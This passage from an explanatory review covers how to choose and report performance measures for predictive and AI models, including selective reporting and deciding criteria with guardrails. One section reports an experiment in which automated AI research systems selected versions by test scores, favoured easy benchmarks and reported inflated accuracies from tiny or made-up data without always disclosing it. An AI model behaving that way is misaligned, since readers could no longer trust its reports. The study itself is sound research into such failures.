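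Besides properness, Van Calster and colleagues require a measure to be either purely statistical or to account properly for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen of the 32 measures pass both tests. Twelve fail only the properness test, two (the area under the precision-recall curve and part of the area under the ROC curve) fail only the second test, and F1 fails both. The published *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* reports the same totals and, on this basis, recommends the short core set of measures and plots mentioned earlier.

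The preprint seems to mislabel the expected calibration error as strictly proper, though this doesn't affect the totals. A model that gave every woman the overall rate of 49% would also have almost no calibration error, even though it couldn't tell patients apart. Improper measures don't always mislead, however. All eight measures that got worse for ADNEX are improper, but five other improper measures improved.

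### The case for F1, precision-recall area and the Matthews coefficient

Many researchers disagree with these grades, especially those who look for rare events. *VAE-Inf* (2026) presents a method for such problems and tests it on data that include card payments, 0.17% of which are fraudulent. It uses the area under the ROC curve, the area under the precision-recall curve and F1, but warns that the abundant normal cases can dominate the ROC measure.

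Suppose a model screens 100,000 payments, of which 170 are frauds. It catches 136 of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. This looks excellent on a ROC curve, which plots the share of frauds caught (80%) against the false-alarm rate (1%). But the model raises 998 false alarms, so its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is only 12%. Halving the false alarms would raise precision to 21% but move the point on the ROC curve by only half a percentage point. Investigators who have to check every alarm would care a great deal about that improvement.

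The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, so it makes such changes easy to see. *Thrifty wide-context models of B cell receptor somatic hypermutation*, a study of mutations in immune cells, points out that the curve stays the same however many easy, correctly ignored cases are added. Readers can also compare a score with the base rate, because random guessing gives an area under the curve equal to the share of positive cases, as *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* notes.

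Some of the arguments for these measures are weaker. *Leakage-Safe Precision-Aware Dual-Branch FT-Transformer for Population-Scale Heart Disease Risk Prediction* puts recall, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve first because accuracy misleads when one class is rare. That is true, but it doesn't justify preferring F1 to other alternatives, such as net benefit.

Van Calster and colleagues reply that the critics of the ROC area confuse how rare an event is with how harmful a mistake is. Discrimination measures aren't supposed to reflect that harm. An evaluator who wants to account for it should state how harmful each kind of mistake is and use a measure of utility. F1 accounts for harm indirectly by ignoring true negatives, which for ADNEX are the women correctly spared advanced surgery. It also depends on which outcome the evaluator calls positive. The original model's F1 is 0.818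 when cancer is the positive outcome and 0.763, for the same decisions, when a benign tumour is.

Their objection applies only to models that support medical decisions. They accept that true negatives may hardly matter in some other fields, and they make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where true negatives can't be counted. So the fraud example doesn't really contradict them, although a bank that knows the cost of a missed fraud and of a needless check could calculate net benefit too.

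In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject the general claim that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is better than AUROC for comparing models when positives are rare. They also show that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positives are more common. A developer who selects models by AUPRC could therefore serve a high-risk group better at the expense of a low-risk one.

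The Matthews coefficient has a different defence. It is the correlation between the classifications and the true outcomes:

(TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where T and F stand for true and false, and P and N for positive and negative. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that a high value guarantees high sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value all at once. The ROC area gives no such guarantee, and in particular a model can have a large ROC area and low precision, as in the fraud example.

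They also object that the ROC area includes a region where both sensitivity and specificity are below 50%. This objection is less persuasive, because the region adds the same 0.25 to the score of nearly every useful model and so can't change which of two such models scores higher.

The guarantee is useful to someone who needs all four rates to be high. With ADNEX, though, doctors accept a low specificity to miss fewer cancers, which lowers the coefficient. Chicco and Jurman use a cut-off of 50%, but the coefficient is still improper there. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the true model scored 0.308 at that cut-off and a version that exaggerated every risk scored 0.336.

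Jurman has since moved closer to the critics. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a June 2026 editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, describes both F1 and the Matthews coefficient as unstable because they change with how common the disease is. If ADNEX kept its original sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 5% of tumours were malignant, its Matthews coefficient would drop from 0.625 to 0.27 and its F1 from 0.818 to 0.22. The editorial calls for calibration and for net benefit at clinically relevant cut-offs, much as Van Calster and colleagues do.

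The two groups still disagree about the ROC area. Cabitza and colleagues call it misleading because it covers every cut-off, including ones no doctor would use. They suggest either average net benefit or a "local" ROC area over the relevant range. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using part of the ROC area, since a fixed minimum sensitivity can correspond to very different cut-offs in different hospitals. They keep the full area, but only as a measure of discrimination, and agree with Cabitza and colleagues that even a very high value does not show that a model is useful.

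## What is known about selective reporting of AI results

When measures disagree, as they did for the ovarian cancer model, a developer can choose which ones to show. It is hard to find out how often developers do this because most of the evidence is unpublished. Some researchers have detected unpublished tests while the tests were running. Others have looked for suspicious patterns in published scores, or tested whether automated researchers would pick the flattering result when given the chance.

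### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could anonymously test several versions of a model on the website Chatbot Arena and publish the score of only one. They collected about 5,800 head-to-head comparisons between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta had 43. Reka, a small company, had one private version,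 and academic laboratories had none.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result, as the earlier calculations showed. Singh and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. They put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures can't both be right, because testing more versions can't lower the expected best score. The gain also depends on how much the simulated versions differ. It is all luck if they are equally good, but part of it is real if some are better, and picking the best one is then ordinary product development.

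In their live experiment, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so voters probably preferred one version to the other.

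These margins allow a rough estimate of how much luck inflates a best-of-27 score. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. With four times as many votes, the excess would be about 11 points. Both figures are far below 100, but they are enough to move a model up several places where 17 points spans four other models.

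The advantage from luck disappears if the site scores the chosen version only on votes cast after the choice. Any real advantage would remain, though it might reflect the tastes of Arena voters more than general ability. Private testing can also help a developer learn those tastes, because each version collects requests from visitors. Singh and colleagues received 5.9% of Arena requests with one version and 19.4% with three.

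The site's operators disputed the criticism, saying that they had already described pre-release testing in public and that there was no point in listing scores for models nobody could use. The second reply doesn't fully address the objection, because readers need to know that the published score was the best of 27 even if they have no use for the other 26.

Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. Several of them also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site was showing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models. The conflict of interest matters little for the count of private versions, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the simulations, which depend on the researchers' choice of assumptions.

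### Why most benchmark scores are missing

On ordinary benchmarks, a developer can run any number of tests and publish only some of them. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected the scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations (a model with particular settings) on 148 benchmarks, and called the collection WildScores. It contains 5,371 of the 52,392 possible scores, or 10.3%, which is about 15 benchmarks per configuration. The share is probably even lower in the complete public record, because Lin and Lin left out models and benchmarks with too few scores.

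Even very similar benchmarks often have scores for different models. Lin and Lin matched each benchmark to the one with the most similar description and checked how many models had scores on both. Typically, only 36% of the models with a score on one also had a score on the other.

Even in a table that is 90% empty, most of the gaps could have innocent explanations. Some benchmarks have become too easy to be informative. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found that none of the four leading international developers it surveyed still reported MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The reported scores for the Indian model Sarvam-105B were 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500. The leading developers' models would surely have scored well too, so the developers can't have left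 these results out to hide poor scores.

Many results are also missing because the benchmark didn't exist when the developer reported on the model, and developers have little reason to go back and test a model they have already replaced. Cost is another obstacle, especially when a benchmark consists of long tasks that each need ten or fifteen runs, as in Anthropic's tests. Other benchmarks don't apply to the model, such as an image test for a model that reads only text.

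Developers may also drop a benchmark because it is faulty. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major problems in about a quarter of them. Some of these are probably false alarms. The paper also notes that OpenAI had independently found the grading in SWE-bench Verified unreliable and stopped using the benchmark in its internal evaluations. Unreliable grading is a good reason to stop reporting a score, but a developer might look harder for it when the score is disappointing, which is the problem Gelman and Loken described with survey questions.

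Independent testers leave gaps as well. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests, has no model to promote, but when Lin and Lin used its results for 605 configurations on 14 benchmarks, 36% of the possible scores were missing. That is a far smaller share than in WildScores, but the comparison isn't quite fair because 14 benchmarks are much easier to cover than 148.

Agarwal and Jain list four possible reasons for a missing score: the developer never ran the test, ran it without publishing the result, left it out for strategic reasons, or had no use for it. The public record gives no way to separate these cases, so Agarwal and Jain don't try to. Lin and Lin likewise say they could not identify the process that produced the gaps in WildScores.

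Why scores are missing affects how far a reader can trust the ones that remain. Lin and Lin took an almost complete table of older results and deleted some scores. The remaining scores were a poorer guide to the models when the deletions depended on how well the models did than when they were random. Someone who ranks models from published scores is assuming, usually without saying so, that the real gaps are closer to random.

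### Do the benchmarks that developers report flatter their models?

If developers favour benchmarks that make their models look good, those models should do worse on the benchmarks that nobody reports. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their method, explained in a later section, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one capability number.

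They calculated this number twice for each model, once on nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported and once on ten that none of them had. All 19 benchmarks dated from 2024 or later, which made the two groups roughly equal in difficulty. If developers were choosing to report benchmarks on which their models score well, or training their models specially for the ones they report, the first number should be higher.

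It was 0.12 units higher on average. The leading models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals about a fifth of a year's progress (Ho and colleagues call it a sixth). To see whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues split the benchmarks into two random groups 100 times and measured the gap each time. They repeated this with different benchmarks as the fixed point of the scale. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, which means random groups fairly often produced gaps as large as the real one.

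This result does not rule out a real gap. Judging from the average p-value, the standard error is probably between 0.10 and 0.15 units. The data would therefore fit either no gap or a gap of 0.3 units, which is more than half a year's progress, but a gap of a full year's progress would be hard to reconcile with them. A gap of 0.3 units matters among the leaders, since the ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other.

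The test also can't detect some kinds of selection. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability. If every model gained equally from special training for the reported benchmarks, the method would rate those benchmarks as easy, and the capability estimates wouldn't change. The test could detect only a boost that differs between models.

Another weakness is that a benchmark counts as reported if any one of the eight developers has published a score on it. Suppose one company reports only coding tests, where its models are strong, and another reports only image tests. Both kinds of test count as reported, so the effects of the two companies' choices may cancel out. Ho and colleagues found some specialisation. Anthropic's models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse than expected on one that involves images, while some of Google's showed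 the opposite pattern. Specialisation is also another innocent reason why a company's results table might look selective, because a company that builds a model for programmers will naturally report programming scores.

The test is also poorly suited to detecting suppressed results, because some of the scores come from Epoch's own tests. A developer could hide every bad result it obtained without affecting those scores. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the study, and two of the study's authors work there. There is no sign that this influenced the result, and the code is public.

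### Published scores just above round numbers

Medical research has a published record large enough to check for selective reporting across thousands of studies. Researchers often follow a convention of calling a prediction model acceptable, good or excellent when its area under the ROC curve reaches 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. A model that scores 0.80 separates patients barely better than one that scores 0.79, so if nobody cared about the cut-offs, a chart of all published values should be smooth around them.

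*Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* (White and colleagues, 2023) presents such a chart, drawn from 306,888 values in the abstracts of medical papers. It shows more values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below, than a smooth curve would.

This pattern is difficult to explain without some kind of selection. Researchers may have changed the analysis until the score passed the threshold, for example by trying another set of predictors or removing a few patients who lowered the score. The same pattern would also arise if researchers did one honest analysis but mentioned the score in the abstract only when it sounded good, or if journals preferred papers whose models qualified as "excellent". The chart can't distinguish between these explanations or show that any particular paper is misleading, because a score of 0.81 looks the same whether or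 not researchers changed the analysis to reach it.

The study also covers much more than AI, and many of its values come from simple statistical models or single blood tests. It is still relevant to AI developers, who have their own targets, such as a round 90% on a well-known benchmark or one point more than the current record.

### An experiment with automated researchers

When an AI system carries out a research project from start to finish, investigators can rerun the project with different results and see whether the report changes. This is rarely possible with human researchers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*.

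They invented a task so that the systems couldn't have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a program has to learn a hidden rule that accepts some rows and rejects others. The two measures are versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours, and neither is a better measure of success.

Luo and colleagues then made the measures disagree. In half of the runs, they reversed the correct answers for 30% of the test rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more. A simple program then scored 68% on the shape-weighted measure and 71% on the colour-weighted one. In the other runs they did the same with colours, and the program scored 67% for shape and 62% for colour. They also varied which measure the instructions listed first, and ran every combination ten times.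 The table shows what the systems reported. No run reported the colour-weighted measure alone.

| System | Listed first | More flattering measure | Shape only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 3 | 7 | 0 |
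| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Of the 80 runs, 13 reported only the more flattering measure and 12 reported only the less flattering one, so there is no sign that the systems chose measures by their results. The order in which the instructions listed the measures mattered much more. When the shape-weighted measure came first, Agent Laboratory used it alone every time. According to its records, it decided this while planning, before it had any results. The AI Scientist v2 often ignored both measures and reported another, such as F1. These choices are careless, but they don't consistently favour the system's own method.

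The next experiment gave a very different result. Both systems try several versions of a project and then pick one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave them five finished versions, ranked in the same order from best to worst on the training, validation and test data. Validation data is meant for choosing between versions, and test data should not affect that choice. They then swapped the test scores so that the best version had the worst score and the worst version had the best, changing nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

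Both systems chose the top version less often after the swap. Agent Laboratory's rate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%, and The AI Scientist v2's fell from 82% to 31.5%. The AI Scientist v2 also chose the worst version 49% of the time after the swap, having never chosen it before. Each figure comes from 200 trials, ten on each of 20 projects. Trials on the same project resemble each other, so they provide weaker evidence than 200 independent trials would, but the changes are too large for this to matter much.

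The systems have some reason to reject a version with excellent training results and a terrible test score, because it appears to have memorised its training data. A careful human might reject it too. The mistake is in the design, which gives the test scores to the part of the system that chooses the version. The chosen version's test score is then the best of several and will tend to be too high, even if nobody intended to mislead.

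When Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 the best existing score on each of 20 benchmarks and asked it to choose four, 47% of its choices came from the easiest fifth. Without those scores, the share was 18%. In a separate set of 20 runs, it reported test accuracies of 97% or more four times, although wrong answers in the data should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%. It had tested on smaller samples or on data it had made up, and its papers did not always disclose this.

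Such problems would be hard to notice from the finished papers alone. Luo and colleagues asked another AI model to look for four kinds of fault, in a collection where half the projects had the fault in question. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and the full record of the work. For selection after the fact, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%.

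Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, and both ran on models that have since been surpassed. Newer models may follow instructions about measures more faithfully, but they would not necessarily fix the selection problem, which affects any system that compares test scores before choosing what to report.

### Two audits of missing measures

In some research fields, papers routinely leave out measures that could change the conclusion. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (Thomas, 2026) checked 40 papers on methods that use results from earlier, related problems to choose which experiment to run next. The two natural ways to score such a method are by whether it has found the best option by the end and by how quickly it finds good options along the way. Only 20% of the papers reported both kinds of measure. Half reported several measures of one kind, and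 30% reported a single measure.

The choice of performance measure can decide which method appears better. On a drug-response dataset, with 100 experiments allowed, a method called REIGN found the best drug 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% for a simple "greedy" method, which always tries the option that looks best so far. But the greedy method found good drugs faster. An author promoting either method could show a clear win by reporting only one of these measures.

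Thomas's audit gives no evidence of selective reporting, and Thomas doesn't accuse anyone of it. Authors may have used one kind of measure because earlier papers did, or because it suited their application. Showing selective reporting would require knowing that the missing measure was worse, and Thomas did not recalculate it for the 40 papers. Only one person coded the papers, so the percentages also depend on that person's judgement, but Thomas recorded a quotation for each decision so that others can check it.

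The second audit does include such a recalculation. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (Huang, Knight and Naprienko, 2025) examines a benchmark in which programs search large collections of molecules for ones that act on a given protein. The score for each protein is the number of active molecules in the program's top 1%, divided by the number that random picking would find. The benchmark covers 15 proteins, so a paper has to summarise 15 scores.

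The developers of a system called CHEESE used the median to summarise one of their comparisons. Their two methods had medians of 1.46 and 1.80, ahead of 1.31 for a simple method that compares the chemical structures of molecules. When Huang and colleagues calculated the means from the same scores, the simple method came out ahead, with 2.49 against 2.18 for each CHEESE method. They point out that the median was the only statistic that favoured CHEESE.

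This reversal comes from one of the 15 scores, which depends on a single molecule. On a target called OPRK1, the simple method scored 16.67 and both CHEESE methods scored zero. The test set for that target has only six active molecules, and the simple method got its score by putting one of them in its top 1%. Without this target, the simple method's mean falls to 1.48, while the means for CHEESE rise to 2.33. The usual reason to prefer a median is that it resists such outliers, so the CHEESE developers had a respectable argument for using it.

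They had also published all 15 scores for each method, which let Huang and colleagues calculate the means. That makes deliberate concealment unlikely. The better criticism is that neither summary supports a firm ranking, because one molecule can reverse it. Huang and colleagues' main complaint about the benchmark, that some of its test molecules closely resemble the training molecules, is also more serious than the choice of average.

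### How strongly the studies point to deliberate selection

The Chatbot Arena audit is the strongest evidence that AI developers deliberately choose among results. It found that a developer had deliberately tested 27 versions of a model, and that the site let developers withhold the scores they did not want to publish. But companies also have an honest reason to test many versions, because they have to decide which one to release, so the audit is much weaker evidence that they intend to deceive.

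The surplus of medical scores just above round numbers comes second. It reflects choices across a huge literature, and ability alone can't explain it. It ranks lower because editors as well as authors may have made those choices, and authors can drift towards a better number without realising it, as Gelman and Loken argue.

The experiment with automated researchers has the best design, since Luo and colleagues changed only the test scores and saw the choices change. It still ranks third because it is doubtful whether such software selects anything deliberately, and because the same systems did not favor measures that made their results look better.

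The LIT-PCBA case is weak evidence of selective reporting, and the audit of 40 optimisation papers is weaker still, because it shows only that selection would have been easy. The gaps in WildScores are compatible with almost any amount of selection, including none. Epoch's test is the only study here that looked for a general bias towards benchmarks that make a model look good. It found a difference in the suspected direction, but one small enough to be due to chance.

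## Naming one deciding criterion and giving the other measures a role

A deciding criterion is the one measure, or explicit rule, that the evaluator chooses to settle the question and announces before seeing any scores. This prevents anyone from picking the flattering result afterwards. The alternative is a dashboard, a report that shows many measures side by side and leaves open which one decides. A report with a deciding criterion can contain the same numbers as a dashboard, but readers can draw different conclusions from the two.

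When a developer reports many measures without naming a deciding one, the model can hardly fail, because the developer can present a chance improvement on any of them as progress. Naming a deciding criterion also defines what would count as failure. The FDA, for example, explains in its *Guidance Recap Podcast* that it won't approve a drug that fails to show an effect on its primary endpoints, the outcomes the agency requires for approval.

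An evaluator who names one deciding criterion also doesn't need to correct for the other measures, because the model has only one way to succeed, even if the evaluator computes 19 others. For the same reason, the FDA sees no multiplicity problem in a trial with one primary endpoint. It doesn't ask for a correction on exploratory endpoints either, because companies generally don't draw conclusions from them. That reason no longer holds if a company presents an exploratory result as its main finding.

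Naming a deciding criterion also settles trade-offs before anyone knows which side they favour. If the surgeons in the ovarian cancer example had agreed beforehand how bad a missed cancer was, the model's advocate and its critic would both have had to use net benefit.

### Primary endpoints, overall evaluation criteria and limits

Medical trials assign these roles most strictly. The FDA distinguishes primary endpoints from secondary ones, which can show further benefits, and exploratory ones, which can suggest new hypotheses. A company can formally test the secondary endpoints once the drug has shown an effect on the primary one.

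A trial's primary endpoint may differ from the outcome patients care about most. In some cancer trials, the primary endpoint is the time until the disease gets worse or the patient dies, and overall survival is secondary. The disease usually gets worse before it kills, so the trial can detect an effect sooner and with fewer patients. But a drug may meet the primary endpoint by slowing the disease without helping patients live longer.

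A deciding criterion can also combine two endpoints in one rule. In the FDA's migraine example, a drug must improve both the share of patients free of pain after two hours and the share free of their most bothersome other symptom. This rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the drug has only one way to succeed. A burn treatment that could succeed through either faster healing or less scarring has two ways, so the company must correct for testing both.

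Technology companies face the same problem in A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend computing hundreds of measures for insight but deciding by one, the "overall evaluation criterion". This criterion should be measurable within about two weeks and predict the long-term results the company wants.

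Many obvious candidates fail that second condition. Profit is a poor criterion because a company can increase it for a few weeks by raising prices. A search engine's market share is worse, because people who can't find an answer search again, so a bad search engine gets more queries. Kohavi and Longbotham prefer the number of sessions per user, which rises when people choose to come back. But detecting a change of a given size takes more users with this measure than with most, and running the experiment longer doesn't help as it does with other measures. As in the cancer trials, the measure closest to the real goal can be the hardest to use.

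One of their examples comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, where the criterion was to increase revenue per user without degrading the main measures of user engagement. A new format that added extra links to advertisements raised revenue, so a team that looked only at revenue would have launched it. But the format also slowed the page and worsened the engagement measures, probably because the ads took up more space. Bing offset the extra space by showing fewer ads per search. The new format still brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year, with no net effect on users.

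Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, gives a simpler form for machine learning: optimise one measure and set a limit on each of the others. Suppose a team has three classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 ms |
| B | 92% | 95 ms |
| C | 95% | 1,500 ms |

Ng finds it unnatural to subtract a multiple of running time from accuracy. If the product needs an answer within 100 milliseconds, the team can discard C and choose B, the more accurate of the other two. For a device that listens for a spoken command, Ng suggests minimising the share of commands it misses, provided it wakes by mistake no more than once in 24 hours. Google similarly advises developers to agree on a single measure to optimise and to set separate goals that a model must meet to be acceptable.

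### From the decision to the criterion

An evaluator should start by writing down the decision, such as whether to replace the current model or which patients to send for surgery. "Is the new model better?" is too vague because it leaves out who will act on the answer and what else they could do.

The next step is to state how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Van Calster and colleagues recommend listing the four possible outcomes for a patient (a correct or incorrect classification, with or without the disease) and discussing with doctors how much each one matters. These judgements determine the cut-off. They advise against choosing the cut-off that maximises a statistical measure such as sensitivity plus specificity, because that treats the two mistakes as equally important.

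The criterion should depend on how bad each kind of error is, and choosing a formula before considering this can lead to the wrong model. In one of Ng's examples, one cat detector has a precision of 95% and a recall of 90%, and another has 98% and 85%. Ng suggests combining the two figures into F1, which is 92.4% for the first detector and 91.0% for the second. For every 1,000 real cats, the first detector finds 50 more than the second and raises 30 more false alarms, so it is the better choice unless a false alarm is more than 1.67 times as bad as a missed cat. F1 is probably good enough for a cat app. But if the detector looked for faults on a production line and every alarm stopped the line, the second might well be better despite its lower F1.

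Finally, every other measure gets a role. A guardrail measure need not improve but must not fall below a stated limit. A diagnostic measure helps explain why the criterion changed. An exploratory measure can suggest what to test next, but nobody should draw a conclusion from it. Experiments also need measures that check whether the experiment ran correctly. *A dirty dozen* (2017), a summary of common mistakes in Microsoft's A/B tests, gives the example of checking whether the two versions received the planned numbers of users, because the other results may be worthless if they didn't.

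Many evaluators test a guardrail poorly by checking only that it shows "no significant decline", which a small enough test will almost never find. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineering and computer science students, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends choosing the largest acceptable loss in advance and checking that the whole confidence interval stays within it. In one example, a lightweight program for scheduling computer jobs uses 40% less computing power than a heavier one, and its delay may be up to 2% longer. The interval for the difference in delay runs from 1.1% shorter to 1.4% longer, so the program passes. If the interval had reached 3% longer, the program would have failed, even though the difference would not have been significant.

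*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify combines these roles. In one example, a change should increase the minutes of music that people play, and the guardrail is the minutes of podcasts, in case the extra music only replaces them. Spotify also tests both measures, and the share of users whose app crashes, for a significant change in the wrong direction. This second test can detect a loss that is within the guardrail's limit. If the limit is a loss of two points and the interval runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a loss of 0.5, the measure passes the guardrail test but has clearly got worse.

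Schultzberg and colleagues doubt that a single overall criterion suits every company. Designing one takes long research and wide agreement, a large business may be too varied for one criterion, and a complicated formula can leave teams unable to understand their own results. They prefer a written rule that specifies the decision for every possible combination of results. Such a rule is still a deciding criterion as defined here, because it sets in advance what counts as failure. They also show that guardrails that must all pass don't need a stricter significance level, although each one gives a good product another chance to fail by bad luck.

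### Recommended sets of measures

For medical models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a core set of four items:

- the area under the ROC curve, for how well the model ranks patients;
- a calibration plot, which compares estimated risks with how often the disease occurred;
- net benefit, plotted over the range of cut-offs that doctors consider reasonable;
- a plot of the estimated risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the disease.

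They don't name one of these as the deciding criterion, but their argument points to net benefit. They say that good discrimination and calibration can't justify using a model in practice. The other items are more like diagnostics. Poor discrimination suggests that the model needs better predictors, and poor calibration can mean that its developers have misunderstood the setting where doctors will use it.

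In radiology, a committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine published a checklist for reviewers, *Best Practices and Checklist for Reviewing Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Imaging Papers* (Kline, Kitamura and colleagues, 2025). Under one item, authors should identify a primary measure and explain why they chose it. The better of the item's two examples is specificity at 95% sensitivity for a model meant to screen out healthy patients without missing sick ones, because the measure follows from the model's purpose. The other example, the area under the ROC curve, would fit almost any model. The item doesn't require authors to choose the measure before they see the results, so they could pick it afterwards and still comply.

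Kline and colleagues also consider it ideal to report sensitivity, specificity, precision, negative predictive value, accuracy, the ROC area and F1, and to add the Matthews coefficient and the precision-recall curve when one class is rare. Only the ROC area is also in the core set of Van Calster and colleagues, who warn against most of the others as improper or unclear. They accept sensitivity paired with specificity, or precision paired with negative predictive value, as a descriptive extra. An author who has to satisfy both groups can report the core set first and list the remaining measures as diagnostics.

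Krishnamachari's advice for engineers is the most explicit about timing. Researchers should choose one primary measure tied to their main claim before they run the experiment, and report a few secondary measures whether or not these favor the new method. The secondary measures should include memory, energy and running time, because a method that gains 3% on the primary measure but needs ten times the resources is not clearly better.

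### A support chatbot with 20 measures

In an invented example, a telephone company is deciding whether to move all its customers to a new version of its support chatbot, which it can score in 20 ways. For four weeks, it randomly assigns 20,000 customers to the new version and 20,000 to the current one.

When the chatbot can't solve a problem, a human agent takes over, which costs about $6. If the chatbot closes the conversation without solving the problem, the customer usually calls later, which costs the company about the same, so both outcomes can count equally as failures. The new version costs six cents more per conversation to run, so it has to solve one more problem per hundred conversations to pay for itself ($0.06/$6 = 1%).

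The criterion counts a conversation only if it ends without an agent and the customer doesn't come back with the same problem within seven days. Without the second condition, a chatbot that drives customers away would score well, like the bad search engine that gets more queries.

| Role | Measure | Limit or use |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding criterion | Problems solved with no agent and no repeat contact within seven days | The 95% interval for the gain must lie above 1 point |
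| Guardrail | Serious errors about bills or contracts, in 8,000 conversations per version that staff check | The interval must exclude a rise of 0.5 points |
| Guardrail | Showing a customer someone else's personal data | No confirmed case |
| Guardrail | Problems solved for customers who don't write in English | The interval must exclude a fall of 3 points |
| Guardrail | Waiting time | At least 95% of replies within 4 seconds |
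| Diagnostics: outcomes | Transfers to agents; repeat contacts; abandoned conversations; satisfaction rating; length of the agent's call after a transfer | To see where a gain or loss comes from |
| Diagnostics: answers | Recognising the topic; choosing the right help page; score on 500 written test questions; refusing reasonable requests; similarity to agents' answers | To find what to repair |
| Diagnostics: style and running | Tone; readability; messages per conversation; words per reply; computing cost | To check assumptions, such as the six cents |

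At the end of the test, the new version has solved 64.8% of problems and the old one 62.0%. The gain is 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.5 and an interval from 1.9 to 3.7, so the new version meets the criterion. Both versions have a serious error rate of 1.5%, with an interval of 0.4 points either way. Replies are fast enough, and staff find no case of leaked personal data. Finding none is reassuring but limited evidence, because with no cases in 20,000 conversations the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 7,000.

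The remaining guardrail fails. Among customers who don't write in English (6,000 for each version), the share of problems solved falls from 55.0% to 53.4%. The interval for the change runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 0.2, so the data don't rule out a fall of more than three points. A dashboard would probably show this result as "no significant change".

The company therefore doesn't replace the chatbot for everyone. It could still consider the new version for English speakers, for whom the share rose from 65.0% to 69.7%. Ideally the plan would have included this option, because choosing a group after seeing the results is another way to pick out a favourable result. But the gain has a standard error of only about 0.6 points, so luck in picking the better of two groups can't explain it. The diagnostics can now help the developers fix the new version. If it recognises topics less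 often in Spanish, for example, they can start there.

Suppose instead that the gain in solved problems had been too small to meet the criterion but the tone rating had risen significantly. A team looking at a dashboard could have launched because of the better tone, but under the company's rule it would only be something to build on in the next version. If the true gain is one point or less, the new version has at most a 2.5% chance of meeting the criterion by luck, and the guardrails can only lower the chance of a wrong launch.

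### The case for the dashboard

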